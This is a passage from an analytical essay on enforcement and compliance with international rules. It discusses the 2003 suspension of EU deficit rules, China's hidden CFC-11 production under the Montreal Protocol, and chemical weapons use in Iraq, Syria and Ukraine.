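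Of the eight smaller countries, only Austria, Finland and the Netherlands had opposed the suspension, but most of the eight didn't change their conduct, whichever side they had taken. Belgium, Finland, Ireland and Luxembourg stayed within the limit throughout, as did Spain, a larger country. The Netherlands exceeded it slightly in 2003 and was back under it a year later. Austria was the only country to exceed it for the first time after the vote, and it did so for one year. Portugal and Greece are the most likely to have imitated France and Germany, because their deficits grew after 2003, but both had already been above the limit for years. Greece also falsified its statistics, which suggests it thought others still cared about the rule.

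Other governments used less blatant accounting tricks. Afflatet cites research by Jürgen von Hagen and Guntram Wolff, who compared changes in debt with reported deficits and found extensive creative accounting in Greece, Finland and Luxembourg. The table may therefore overstate compliance.

Afflatet also tested whether deficits changed after 2003, using data from 1995 to 2015 and controlling for growth, unemployment and elections. Budget balances in the twelve countries were 0.16 per cent of GDP worse after the vote, a difference that is not statistically significant. But the estimate is imprecise, and a deterioration of about 0.9 per cent is also compatible with the data. Primary balances, which leave out interest payments, worsened significantly, by 1.38 per cent of GDP. Interest costs had fallen, and most governments spent the savings. Primary balances also worsened across the whole EU,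 including in countries outside the euro that couldn't be fined, so the vote is probably not the main reason.

The secretariat of the European Fiscal Board, which advises the Commission, keeps a longer record, described in *Numerical compliance with EU fiscal rules* (Larch and Santacroce 2020). It ignores legal exceptions and counts a country as compliant if its deficit is within 3 per cent, or is above it by at most 0.5 per cent for a single year. The original euro countries complied with the deficit rule in 73 per cent of cases from 1998 to 2007, 31 per cent from 2008 to 2011 and 72 per cent from 2012 to 2019. The first period includes years before and after the 2003 vote, so these averages can't show whether compliance changed then. But compliance recovered after the much worse collapse of 2008 to 2011, which is unusual for a rule that is losing its force.

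Compliance also differed widely and persistently between countries. Across the Pact's four numerical rules, Finland, Luxembourg and Sweden complied at least two thirds of the time, while France, Italy, Greece and Portugal complied a third of the time or less. Fernandes (2014), in *National Budgets and European Surveillance*, finds that France met the deficit limit in only seven of 17 years.

### A bad example or a bad rule

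Several German economists, including Issing and Hans-Werner Sinn, have argued that Germany's breach encouraged other countries to run up deficits and debts. The timing doesn't fit that argument well, because most of the violators in the table already had deficits above 3 per cent before the Council let anyone off, and the number of violators fell afterwards.

The economy explains more. Growth slowed after the technology boom ended in 2000, tax revenues fell, and deficits widened without any government deciding to spend more. The fixed limit then required spending cuts or tax rises that could worsen the slowdown. Larch and Santacroce find that compliance with the deficit rule generally rises and falls with the economy. They also see the 2003 dispute as a sign that views were changing about whether budgets should mainly limit debt or stabilise the economy.

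Another explanation, from Afflatet, is that the Pact had little authority left to lose by 2003. Belgium and Italy had joined the euro with debts far above 60 per cent. Before joining, France had taken over the pension obligations of France Télécom to improve its figures, and Italy had levied a refundable "euro tax". If governments already thought the chance of punishment was close to zero, the vote would hardly have changed their estimate.

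The most serious failure of discipline may have been letting spending grow faster than the underlying economy, which the deficit rule didn't forbid. In 2007 more than 80 per cent of EU countries met the deficit and debt rules, but very few held spending growth to that rate. Booming tax revenues hid the problem until the financial crisis. Fining France and Germany in 2003 might have made the 3 per cent limit more credible, but it wouldn't have forced governments already within the limit to save more.

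The bad-example argument is stronger for enforcement than for budgets. A minister who votes to punish another country may need that country's vote later, and after 2003 every government knew that a country could win enough votes to avoid punishment. Weak reciprocity may explain why lenient enforcement didn't lead to looser budgets, since a government gains nothing extra from its own deficit when a neighbour overspends.

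### Fines that nobody has paid

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Compliance and enforcement* reports that the EU imposed no financial penalties under these rules between 1997 and 2012. In 2015 the Council fined Spain about €19 million for misreporting the Valencia region's deficit figures, not for the deficit itself.

After the debt crisis, a 2011 reform was meant to remove the ministers' discretion. A fine the Commission proposed would now take effect unless a qualified majority of ministers voted against it, a weaker version of the World Trade Organization's rule on retaliation. But the Commission still had to propose the fine. Sacher's doctoral thesis, which examines four cases from after the crisis, starts from the puzzle of why the Commission refrained from using its new power.

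Spain and Portugal came closest to being fined for excessive deficits. In July 2016 the Council found that neither had taken effective action, which exposed each to a fine of up to 0.2 per cent of GDP. Both asked for leniency, the Commission proposed a fine of zero, and the Council agreed in August. Portugal left the excessive deficit procedure in 2017 and Spain in 2019.

The leniency towards Spain and Portugal suggests that a country didn't have to be as powerful as France or Germany to escape a fine. Eyraud and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of bias in favour of large countries between 1999 and 2015. Even so, Italy complained of unequal treatment when the Commission took no action over a forecast French deficit of 3.1 per cent, according to Gulf Times' *How countries keep testing the EU’s fiscal rules*.

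The procedure seems to restrain governments even without fines. Franchino (2024), in *International oversight of fiscal discipline*, counts 52 findings of an excessive deficit between 1994 and 2019. He estimates that a government under scrutiny while it drafts its budget reduces its deficit by about 0.56 per cent of GDP. He argues that this happens because a formal finding gives the opposition and the press a reason to attack the government, and strengthens the finance minister against colleagues who want to spend. Governments enter the procedure when their deficits are unusually large, so some of this reduction may be ordinary recovery, although Franchino controls for economic conditions and for how long each country has been under scrutiny.

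Lenders may also punish countries for breaking the rules. Diaz Kalan, Popescu and Reynaud (2018), in *Thou Shalt Not Breach*, found that countries in the excessive deficit procedure paid a larger interest premium over safe borrowers than other EU countries did. It is hard to tell whether investors were reacting to the broken rule or just to the borrowing. If they were reacting to the broken rule, these defections were punished to some extent, even without fines.

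The EU suspended the limits during the Covid pandemic and reformed the Pact again in 2024. Each government now follows an agreed spending path, and the fine is smaller. The Council of the EU's *Excessive deficit procedure* puts it at up to 0.05 per cent of GDP every six months. A small fine should be easier to impose, though governments may also treat it as a fee for breaking the rules. In 2026 Il Sole 24 Ore's *Stability pact sanctions over a billion every six months* estimated what Italy might owe, but called such sanctions theoretical.

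The reform also made some of the rules easier to keep. By the definitions in the European Fiscal Board's *Compliance Tracker*, a country with debt of 140 per cent of GDP used to have to reduce it by about four percentage points a year. Since 2025, a reduction of one point a year has been enough. Measured compliance could therefore improve even if no government changed its budget.

Enforcement has stayed mild. Belgium had a deficit of about 5.2 per cent of GDP in 2025, and bne IntelliNews' *Bulgaria the latest addition to the EU's Excessive Deficit Club* reports that the Council moved Belgium's deadline from 2027 to 2029 after finding that the country had not submitted an adequate plan. Eleven EU countries exceeded the 3 per cent limit in 2025, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit. The European Commission's *Report prepared in accordance with Article 126(3)* (2026) examined five countries,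 including Germany and Estonia. Estonia had been one of four countries that never exceeded the limit in the 17 years Fernandes studied.

Some of the new borrowing pays for defence, and the EU has allowed it. In March 2025 the Commission invited governments to use an escape clause that lets them exceed their spending paths by up to 1.5 per cent of GDP a year for military purposes, and by July the Council had approved this for 15 countries. A government that uses the clause this way is not breaking the rules. France asked for something similar in 2003, when it wanted military spending left out of its deficit.

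## The ozone treaty and the hidden production of CFC-11

The best-known violation of the ozone treaty was the secret production of CFC-11. No government defended it, whereas France and Germany broke the deficit rules openly and then helped to rewrite them. CFC-11 emissions fell back about a year after the violation became public, although nobody seems to have penalised the country where much of the production took place.

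The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation, by limiting how much of certain chemicals each country may produce and consume. Every state has joined it. The main chemicals are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once put in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. Later amendments added two groups of replacements: hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which damage ozone less, and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which hardly damage it but warm the climate. According to *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024), industrialised countries phased out CFCs by 1995 and developing countries by 2010. Developing countries receive money from a Multilateral Fund that the industrialised parties finance.

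The treaty's limits on CFCs don't apply to emissions. Foam from the 1980s can legally go on leaking CFCs for decades, so finding them in the air doesn't prove that anyone has broken the treaty.

### Making it costly to stay outside

A treaty like this can reward countries that don't join, because CFCs become scarcer and more expensive as members cut production, and a non-party could profit by making them for export. The original wording of UNEP's *Article 4* closed off that market. Parties had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force. They also had to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and then stop importing those from non-parties. From 1993, developing countries in the treaty could no longer export the chemicals to non-parties. UNEP's current text extends the import ban to several more groups of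 chemicals.

These restrictions hurt outsiders more as membership grows. Suppose Arland saves $20 million a year by staying outside and earns $5 million a year from selling refrigerators to each country that might join. If three countries have joined, it loses $15 million and stays out. If five have joined, it loses $25 million and should join too, which increases the loss for the next outsider. A similar threshold process can destroy an agreement, but here each decision to join encourages another.

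The treaty lets the parties exempt a non-party from the trade ban if they find it in full compliance. The ban therefore punishes outsiders for their conduct, not merely for refusing to sign. It is hard to say how much it contributed to universal membership, because developing countries also gained extra time and money by joining. The ban, set out in Article 4, also could not be used against China, which had joined in 1991.

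### What happens to a party that breaks the limits

Under UNEP's *Annex IV*, a party that doubts another's compliance can write to the treaty's secretariat with supporting information. The secretariat has two weeks to send a copy to the accused party, which can reply. A party can also report itself. An Implementation Committee considers the case and makes recommendations to the full meeting of the parties. Under UNEP's *Annex V*, the meeting can offer help, issue a caution, or suspend some of the party's rights, including rights to trade and funding.

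Many cases of non-compliance are small. According to a 2025 recommendation in UNEP's *List of Implementation Committee recommendations*, Israel reported using 4.33 tonnes of HCFCs in 2024, weighted by the damage they do to ozone, against a limit of 1.6. Israel said it was working on a plan to return to compliance.

Russia was a much bigger problem in the 1990s. In 1995 it told the other parties that it could not give up CFCs by the deadline. They supported foreign aid for its phase-out but tied the aid to regular progress reports, and they sought limits on its CFC exports. Russia objected to some of the terms but closed its CFC factories in 2000, and foreign governments paid part of the cost. The export limits were a mild punishment, but the aid probably mattered more, because Russia's industry had little money to convert its factories.

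### An unexplained rise in emissions

China had no such excuse in 2018, because it had reported that it no longer made CFCs. The chemical was CFC-11, which supplies about a quarter of the chlorine reaching the stratosphere. CFC-11 lasts 57.5 years on average, so the atmosphere destroys about 1.7 per cent of it each year. From 2002 to 2012 its concentration fell by only 0.85 per cent a year, because emissions, mostly from old foam, replaced about half of the loss. Scientists expected the decline to speed up as the old stock ran down.

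Instead, the decline slowed by about half after 2012, according to *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018), which used data from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's monitoring network. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres also grew by 50 per cent, which pointed to new emissions in the north. At an observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 levels began to rise and fall with those of other industrial gases that the wind carried from eastern Asia.

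Montzka and colleagues estimated that CFC-11 emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, from about 54,000 to 67,000. Changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere might account for up to half of the increase. Old foam was an unlikely source of the rest, because the share of its CFC-11 leaking out each year would have had to double in 15 years. The researchers concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it, but they couldn't identify the producers.

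The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, looked for the sources of the emissions in China. Its investigators bought chemicals online and found CFC-11 in ready-made mixtures for blowing insulating foam. As Yang recounts, the agency suspected that regulation had created the demand. In 2012 China tightened its fire and energy-efficiency standards for buildings, and in 2013 it began to phase out an HCFC that foam makers used. Prices rose, and some firms secretly went back to CFC-11. The EIA estimated the resulting emissions at 10,307 to 12,165 tonnes a year from 2012 to 2017. This is close to the atmospheric estimate, though the range is suspiciously precise for a secret trade.

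Stronger evidence came in 2019, when Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase in emissions to eastern China. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* noted that most of these emissions came from the provinces of Hebei and Shandong, where much of the foam industry is based.

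### China's response

The EIA released its report just before a meeting of the parties in July 2018. Samoa's delegate warned that if large producers didn't comply, small island states' efforts would be wasted. China's delegation praised the atmospheric study but accused the agency of "baseless accusations" and urged the other parties to condemn the report. It said investigators had followed up on 19 firms and found no evidence of CFC-11 at nine, while nine others were still under investigation and one was awaiting test results.

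The Chinese government took the problem more seriously than its speech suggested. Feng reports in *Ozone-depleting substances test China's commitment to global treaty* that in August a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in London wrote to the Guardian, promising that China would find and stop any illegal production. By November, when the parties met in Quito, China was admitting that its system for monitoring these chemicals was "extremely weak".

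According to the Chinese government's account, reproduced in UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), inspectors visited 1,172 firms between August and October 2018. The authorities fined six of them a total of 1.4 million yuan, or roughly $200,000, for using CFC-11. They also demolished three secret factories, one of them behind a seafood workshop, and in one of these cases they arrested two suspects and pursued others.

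The government also monitored the supply of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11. It is a by-product at a small number of large chemical plants, which are easier to watch than thousands of foam workshops. From June 2019 the government stationed supervisors at all 16 of these plants and ordered the plants to install meters. Ten makers of HCFC-22, a legal refrigerant, set up a hotline with rewards of up to 500,000 yuan for informants.

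But inspectors found very little CFC-11. The Chinese report lists 42.9 tonnes at two of the factories and none at the third. A China Daily report on earlier cases, from 2010 to mid-2018, gives 84 tonnes. The treaty's technical experts estimated illegal production at 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year. Clare Perry of the EIA told Cooling Post, a trade news site, that the three factories were too small to explain it. Either the inspectors missed most of the producers, or most had already closed or moved.

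Even so, emissions fell sharply. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, estimated a drop of 18,000 tonnes (± 6,000) in one year. That left emissions in 2019 at about 52,000 tonnes, close to their level before the increase. Eastern China accounted for about 60 per cent (± 30 percentage points) of the fall from 2014–2017 levels.

The fall in CFC-11 emissions came too early for the pandemic to have caused it, and Montzka and colleagues think enforcement in China and elsewhere is the probable reason. But production may have begun to shrink before the violation became public in May 2018. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride from eastern China, some of which probably escaped from the illegal factories, fell one to two years before emissions of CFC-11 did. If production was already shrinking, exposure and inspections may have ended what remained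 of it.

Most of the illegal CFC-11 probably went into foam, which will leak it into the atmosphere for decades. Montzka and colleagues estimate that unreported production between 2013 and 2018 was 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year, and that 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes had been added to old stocks by 2020. They expect this to raise the chlorine in the atmosphere by less than 2.5 per cent, so the ozone layer should recover without a long delay if production has stopped.

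### Who was punished

The Chinese authorities punished some firms, but not very heavily. The six fines averaged about 233,000 yuan, or $35,000, and a firm that expected to escape inspection might have treated that as a cost of doing business. The government seems to have shared this worry, because it promised in its report to raise fines to deter firms better. Losing a factory or going to prison is more serious, but only a few people are known to have faced either.

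China was responsible too, because the treaty requires each party to keep its production within the limits. There is no good evidence that the central government approved of the factories, but failing to control them could still put China in breach. The other parties did not press that point. In Quito they asked scientists to keep investigating and urged all parties to enforce the ban. The draft described in Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production* was also addressed to all countries. The Multilateral Fund's committee discussed China's monitoring at length and, according to a statement published by UNEP, welcomed some of China's regulatory measures.

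None of these decisions took away China's trade rights, its vote or its access to the fund. Japan came closest to a threat when it said continued production in developing countries might make it difficult to keep supporting the fund at the current level. Yang thinks the episode damaged China's compliance record. China therefore seems to have suffered embarrassment and some loss of trust, but no visible punishment by other states.

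Environmental groups mostly avoided calling for punishment. *Chilling News*, from the American environmental group NRDC, described the parties as a family that had to solve the problem together, and praised China's earlier work on the treaty. This was close to the managerial approach, but China needed laboratories and inspectors, and also the willingness to send the police.

### Why other countries didn't copy it

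The violation spread among firms. The EIA accused 18 companies of using or selling CFC-11, and others could easily join them because the industry had many small producers. The violation might also have spread across borders, since Rigby and colleagues couldn't trace the whole increase and the monitoring stations they used didn't cover all of China, let alone the rest of the world. Still, no other government is known to have allowed CFC-11 production after 2018, and global emissions fell even though wider publicity could have encouraged imitators.

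Secrecy can explain why governments didn't react before 2018. But after the news broke, any foam maker could learn that firms had used CFC-11 for years and that the fines were small. If secrecy had been the main thing protecting the treaty's norm, violations should have increased then.

Emissions began to rise in 2013, but scientists didn't publish their findings until five years later, so quick exposure doesn't explain much either. The response took less time than the detection. Atmospheric monitoring is also better at catching large violations than small ones. The estimated increase had an uncertainty of 5,000 tonnes, so a factory making a few hundred tonnes a year would not have shown up in the global figures. Monitoring did make a large trade hard to hide indefinitely, which may have deterred governments more than small firms.

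Chinese foam makers seem to have cheated because the legal chemicals had become too expensive for them, but most governments had little to gain from allowing CFC-11. Their manufacturers had already bought new equipment, cheaper foam would have added little to the national economy, and permitting CFC-11 openly would have meant a quarrel with every other party. In the repeated game, the gain from defecting was so small that even a low chance of punishment could deter it. This is one of the better explanations for why the cheating did not spread, and it implies that the episode was a fairly easy test for the treaty.

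China's refusal to defend the production also seems important. It disputed the EIA's evidence and methods, but never claimed that CFC-11 was harmless, that its foam makers deserved an exception or that developing countries shouldn't be bound. Other governments therefore had no new argument to cite, unlike those that cited American detention policy after 2001. China's inspections also made its support for the ban more credible than statements alone would have.

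It is hard to tell how much China's response depended on its having little reason to defend the foam makers. They were small, they saved little by using CFC-11, and China was a major exporter of the legal replacements. A government under the same pressure over a strategic industry might have denied the evidence for longer or claimed an exception. The CFC-11 case shows that parties can repair a violation without sanctions when the responsible government wants it to stop, but it offers little evidence about how to persuade an unwilling government.

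Some illegal production of CFC-11 may have continued. Montzka and colleagues estimated that emissions in 2019 were still 2,000 to 24,000 tonnes above what they would have expected from old stocks. Yang reports that scientists detected rising levels of two other controlled gases, HFC-23 and methyl bromide, in 2023 and 2024, which again raised suspicions about China. HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, is a by-product of making HCFC-22. A rise in either gas doesn't prove a violation, since some uses of methyl bromide remain legal and factories may destroy less HFC-23 than they report.

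Several regions still have no monitoring stations. NRDC reports that the parties set aside $400,000 to assess sites for new ones, partly because of the gap between reported and measured HFC-23. The Environmental Investigation Agency said in its *EIA Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation* (2025) that decisions since the CFC-11 episode had mostly dealt with these monitoring gaps and sharing information about illegal trade. The agency wanted the parties to examine enforcement too, including the role of the Implementation Committee.

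## Chemical weapons in Iraq, Syria and Ukraine

China could shut down the CFC-11 trade because private firms ran it and the government had little reason to protect them. But governments themselves usually commit chemical weapons violations, and usually during war, when they care least about other states' disapproval.

Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, and in 1925 the Geneva Protocol prohibited its use in war. The Protocol did not prohibit making or storing it, and many states, including Iraq, reserved the right not to observe the ban towards an enemy that broke it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, closed both gaps. Members may not develop, make, keep or use chemical weapons under any circumstances, and they must destroy their stocks. Their police may use tear gas, but they may not use it as a method of warfare.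 The convention has 193 parties, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. In 2018 an American compliance report, reproduced by Iran Watch, listed four states outside the convention: Israel, which had signed but not ratified, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan.

### Iraq, and the treaty that came afterwards

Iraq invaded Iran in 1980 and was using mustard gas on a large scale by 1983. In 1984 it used tabun, the first confirmed use of a nerve agent in battle. Iraq later told UN inspectors that by 1988 it had used about 1,800 tonnes of mustard gas, 140 tonnes of tabun and 600 tonnes of sarin. The gas killed or injured tens of thousands of Iranians. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft also gassed Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq that Iranian and Kurdish forces had just taken, and killed between 3,000 and 5,000 people.

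Iraq was a party to the Geneva Protocol, so its chemical attacks on Iranian troops breached it. Iraq denied the attacks for most of the war. In July 1988 its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, admitted that Iraq had used chemical weapons but said that Iran had used them first. The evidence that Iran had done so was poor, but the excuse was shrewd because Iraq had reserved the right to respond in kind.

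Other governments did very little about Iraq's use of gas. UN experts confirmed it in 1984, and in 1986 the Security Council condemned Iraq by name in a statement. The Council's resolution after Halabja condemned the use of chemical weapons but told both Iraq and Iran to refrain from it. The United States criticised Iraq publicly in March 1984, restored diplomatic relations with it that November and supplied it with intelligence about Iranian positions. Western countries restricted exports of the ingredients for chemical weapons, and in 1985 they formed the Australia Group to coordinate these controls. The controls made it harder for Iraq to buy the ingredients, but nobody imposed sanctions on Iraq for using gas while the war lasted. The sanctions of 1990 and the forced disarmament of 1991 followed its invasion of Kuwait.

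For a few years the norm seemed to be eroding. Iran built its own chemical weapons late in the war, although it later said it had never used them. In 1987 the United States accused Libya of using gas in Chad, and that same year it resumed making its own chemical weapons after an 18-year pause. In 1988 the director of the CIA said more than 20 countries might be producing chemical weapons.

In 1993, five years later, governments signed a much stronger ban. This is the best evidence in the Iraqi case that unpunished defection need not destroy a norm, but it doesn't show that impunity was harmless. Negotiations had begun before Iraq used gas, and they probably succeeded because the Cold War ended. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy most of their stocks, which removed the main obstacle. The 1991 Gulf War also made Iraqi gas a danger to Western soldiers, and after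 it inspectors publicly destroyed Iraq's arsenal. A government that considered copying Iraq in 1993 had therefore seen it go unpunished for using gas but later lose its chemical weapons.

The drafters seem to have learned from Iraq. The convention has no exception for retaliation, so a government can no longer justify its use of chemical weapons that way, as Aziz did.

### Syria, punished some of the time

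Syria built up a large stock of chemical weapons, mainly to deter Israel. Reports that it was using them in its civil war began in 2012. In August 2013 a sarin attack on Eastern Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people, according to The National's *Syria regains voting rights at UN chemical weapons watchdog* (2026). President Bashar al-Assad's government blamed the rebels. Syria had still not joined the convention at the time, though the Geneva Protocol already bound it.

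President Obama had called the use of chemical weapons a "red line" in 2012, and after the Ghouta attack the United States, Britain and France prepared to bomb Syria. The British parliament voted against taking part, Obama asked Congress for approval, and Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead. Syria joined the convention in October 2013, and by the following summer about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals had left the country. Assad was punished for Ghouta by losing an expensive arsenal, but he escaped the strikes and stayed in power.

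International investigators later concluded that his government had hidden parts of the programme and repeatedly obstructed inspections, The National reports. His forces also began dropping chlorine from helicopters in 2014. Chlorine has many industrial uses, so members may own it, but using it as a weapon is a breach. The Global Public Policy Institute, a Berlin think tank, had counted 336 chemical attacks in the war by early 2019. It attributed about 98 per cent to the government, and most came after the disarmament deal. The government and Russia denied them all. Islamic State, an armed group, used mustard gas.

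The penalties varied a great deal from one attack to the next:

| Attacks | Material penalty |
|---|---|
| Ghouta, August 2013 (sarin) | Loss of the declared arsenal, under threat of strikes |
| Dozens of chlorine attacks, 2014–2016 | None until the United States sanctioned 18 officials in January 2017 |
| Latamenah, March 2017 (sarin and chlorine) | None at the time |
| Khan Shaykhun, April 2017 (sarin, more than 80 dead) | 59 American cruise missiles fired at an airbase |
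| Further chlorine attacks, 2017 and early 2018 | Little beyond sanctions on individuals |
| Douma, April 2018 (chlorine, 43 dead) | American, British and French strikes on three sites |

The missile strikes may have deterred some chemical attacks. International investigators have not attributed any sarin attack to the government after April 2017, and few chemical attacks of any kind were reported after the 2018 strikes. But by the summer of 2018 Assad had retaken most of the besieged districts where his forces had used gas, so he had less use for it. The first strike also did little to reduce chlorine attacks. Assad may have concluded that the United States would bomb him for killing dozens of people with a nerve agent but not for injuring dozens with chlorine. In the repeated game, his estimate of q, the chance of punishment, was probably high for large sarin attacks and low for other chemical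 attacks.

The Security Council could not agree on penalties. Russia and China vetoed sanctions over chlorine attacks in February 2017. That November, Russia vetoed the renewal of the joint UN and OPCW inquiry that had been naming the perpetrators, and the inquiry ended. OPCW inspectors could still establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who.

The convention's members responded in June 2018 by voting 82 to 24 to give the OPCW power to identify perpetrators in Syria. They also allowed it to help any other member identify those behind an attack on its own territory, if that member asks. In 2020 a new investigation team found that the Syrian air force had carried out the Latamenah attacks. A year later the members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported. Russia, China and Iran voted against. The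 organisation had never done this to a member before, according to Newsday.

Losing Syria's voting rights at the OPCW did Assad little harm, and he never met the conditions for regaining them. Rebels overthrew him in December 2024, and their government let inspectors in. In November 2025, the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) authorised the Executive Council to restore Syria's rights, but stated that the decision set no precedent. The Council restored the rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, with 67 states sponsoring the decision, according to DW. The suspension gave the new government a reason to cooperate, though it also wanted foreign aid and recognition.

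The investigators are still examining the old attacks. According to the *Statement by the Delegation of Ukraine* (Permanent Representation of Ukraine to the OPCW, March 2026), they concluded in their fifth report that a Syrian helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder on Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring dozens of civilians. By then, almost ten years had passed since the attack and the government responsible no longer existed.

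### Tear gas in Ukraine

Russia joined the convention in 1997 and finished destroying its declared stocks in 2017. Britain accuses it of using Novichok, a Soviet nerve agent, in the English city of Salisbury in 2018 and against the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. The Salisbury attack led more than 20 countries to expel over 150 Russian officials. In 2019 the convention's members, including Russia, agreed by consensus to add Novichok agents to the list of controlled chemicals. If Britain is right about both attacks, neither the expulsions nor Russia's own agreement to the listing stopped it from using Novichok again.

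In Ukraine, most of the evidence concerns CS, the tear gas many police forces use. It rarely kills outdoors, but it can drive soldiers out of a trench and into gunfire. The OPCW has confirmed CS in samples from the front three times. OPCW (2024) reported it in a grenade and in soil from a Ukrainian trench. A second report, in February 2025, covered three more incidents near the villages of Mariivka and Illinka, and The Moscow Times (2025) noted that the OPCW blamed neither side in it.

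The OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025) describes the third case. On 28 February 2025 a Ukrainian border guard near Mariivka intercepted the video signal of an approaching drone and recognised power lines on the Russian-held side of the Dnieper. The head of the post shot at the drone when it was about 30 metres away. Investigators later collected two grenades, parts of the drone, and soil and vegetation. Two laboratories working separately found CS or related compounds in the grenades and in the ground around them. The OPCW team interviewed witnesses, checked the dates on the digital files, and concluded that the chain of custody was intact. It didn't say who had launched the drone, though the witnesses' account suggests that it came from the Russian-held side.

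On 17 November 2026, Ukraine published its own investigation, carried out with technical help from the OPCW, into an attack near Illinka in September 2024. *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* (Quell, 2026) reports that the investigators relied partly on a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel, which they say shows a drone dropping the grenade. They also traced such grenades to a Russian state manufacturer and a military arsenal, according to UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*. Russia's envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, called the Telegram post a fabrication, according to *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026).

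The claims about Ukraine therefore have very different support:

| Claim | Support by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| CS was present at several Ukrainian positions | OPCW-designated laboratories confirmed it |
| Russian troops dropped a CS grenade near Illinka | Ukraine's inquiry found this; the OPCW endorsed its methods but has not named a perpetrator |
| Russia has used such munitions more than 14,000 times | Ukraine's count |
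| Russia has used chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War | The United States and other Western governments assert it |
| Ukraine has used chloropicrin and tear gas | Russia asserts it |

Together, the first two claims make Russian use of tear gas very likely. The number of attacks is much less certain, because outsiders have checked only a handful of incidents. Ukraine says that use was limited in 2022 and grew after Russia introduced a new grenade at the end of 2023. It counted more than 12,500 incidents by March 2026 and more than 14,000 by November. If those rounded totals are comparable, the rate fell from about 260 a month before March to about 180 afterwards, so the practice is established but may no longer be growing.

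Several governments have punished Russia lightly for using chemical weapons in Ukraine. The United States determined in April 2024 that Russia had used them, and then imposed sanctions (Rozei, *U.S. Accuses Russia of Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*, 2024). The sanctions froze any American assets of three Russian entities and four companies that supported them (The Star, *Russia breached global chemical weapons ban in Ukraine war, US says*, 2024). Britain has also sanctioned Russian officials and organisations. The European Union had 25 people and six companies on its chemical weapons list in late 2025, according to *Ukraine elected to Organization for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*. These measures added little because Russia was already under far heavier sanctions for the invasion itself. The same problem generally arises when a state is breaking a bigger rule at the same time, because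 other governments have already used their strongest penalties.

Russia has also lost its place on the Executive Council. Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia fails for fourth consecutive time to secure seat* reports that in November 2026 it failed to win a seat for the fourth year running, with 46 votes against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia. Unlike Syria after 2021, Russia keeps its vote in the full conference. The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* reports that 34 countries and the EU signed that month's call for Russia to halt its alleged use of chemical weapons, whereas 87 countries had voted to suspend Syria. Part of the gap may reflect caution about the evidence, since the OPCW had formally blamed Syria and has not blamed Russia. Russia also has more friends and trading partners than Syria had.

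### How strong the norm looks now

The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, from October 2026, argues that growing allegations of chemical weapons use around the world show that the norm is eroding. The only country it names, apart from Russia and Syria, is Sudan. The United States determined in 2025 that Sudan had used chemical weapons in its civil war. Sudan appointed a committee to investigate, according to United States (2025), but in November 2026 Britain was still asking Sudan to finish the investigation and share its findings.

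If the American finding is right, Sudan is the most likely imitator, but no public evidence shows that its army took Syria or Russia as a model. Chlorine is cheap, and a desperate army could think of using it without another country's example. The number of allegations also depends on how many wars there are and how many people have cameras.

The number of users is still small. Since the convention took effect, international investigators have found one government, Assad's, responsible for using chemical weapons in war. There is strong evidence against Russia, and Sudan has been openly accused. American compliance reports also name other states. *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, 2022) lists Iran and Myanmar along with Russia and Syria, but those two were accused mainly of failing to declare past activities. A count of three users out of 193 members makes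 the norm look stronger than it is, though, because most members were at peace and had no occasion to break it.

Governments accused of using chemical weapons still deny it. Like the excuses in the *Nicaragua* case, these denials imply that the act would be wrong. Nobody has claimed a right to use sarin, and Russia has not argued that tear gas is too mild to be banned. The United States did argue this in the 1960s, when it used thousands of tonnes of CS, a tear gas, in Vietnam and maintained that the Geneva Protocol didn't cover it. That dispute was about what the ban covered, and the Chemical Weapons Convention later settled it.

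But denial can damage the institution that establishes the facts. After the first finding on Ukraine, the Russian foreign ministry said that the OPCW's staff were "implicated in these underhand dealings", according to TASS's *OPCW technical secretariat involved in Kiev's chemical provocation against Russia* (2024). The director-general had to defend his team's methods at that year's conference, in the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General on Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2024). If enough members stop trusting the laboratories, a violator can endorse the ban without having to answer findings against it. Russia has still kept using the OPCW's procedures. In July 2025 it requested an OPCW technical mission to examine alleged Ukrainian attacks, according to TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*.

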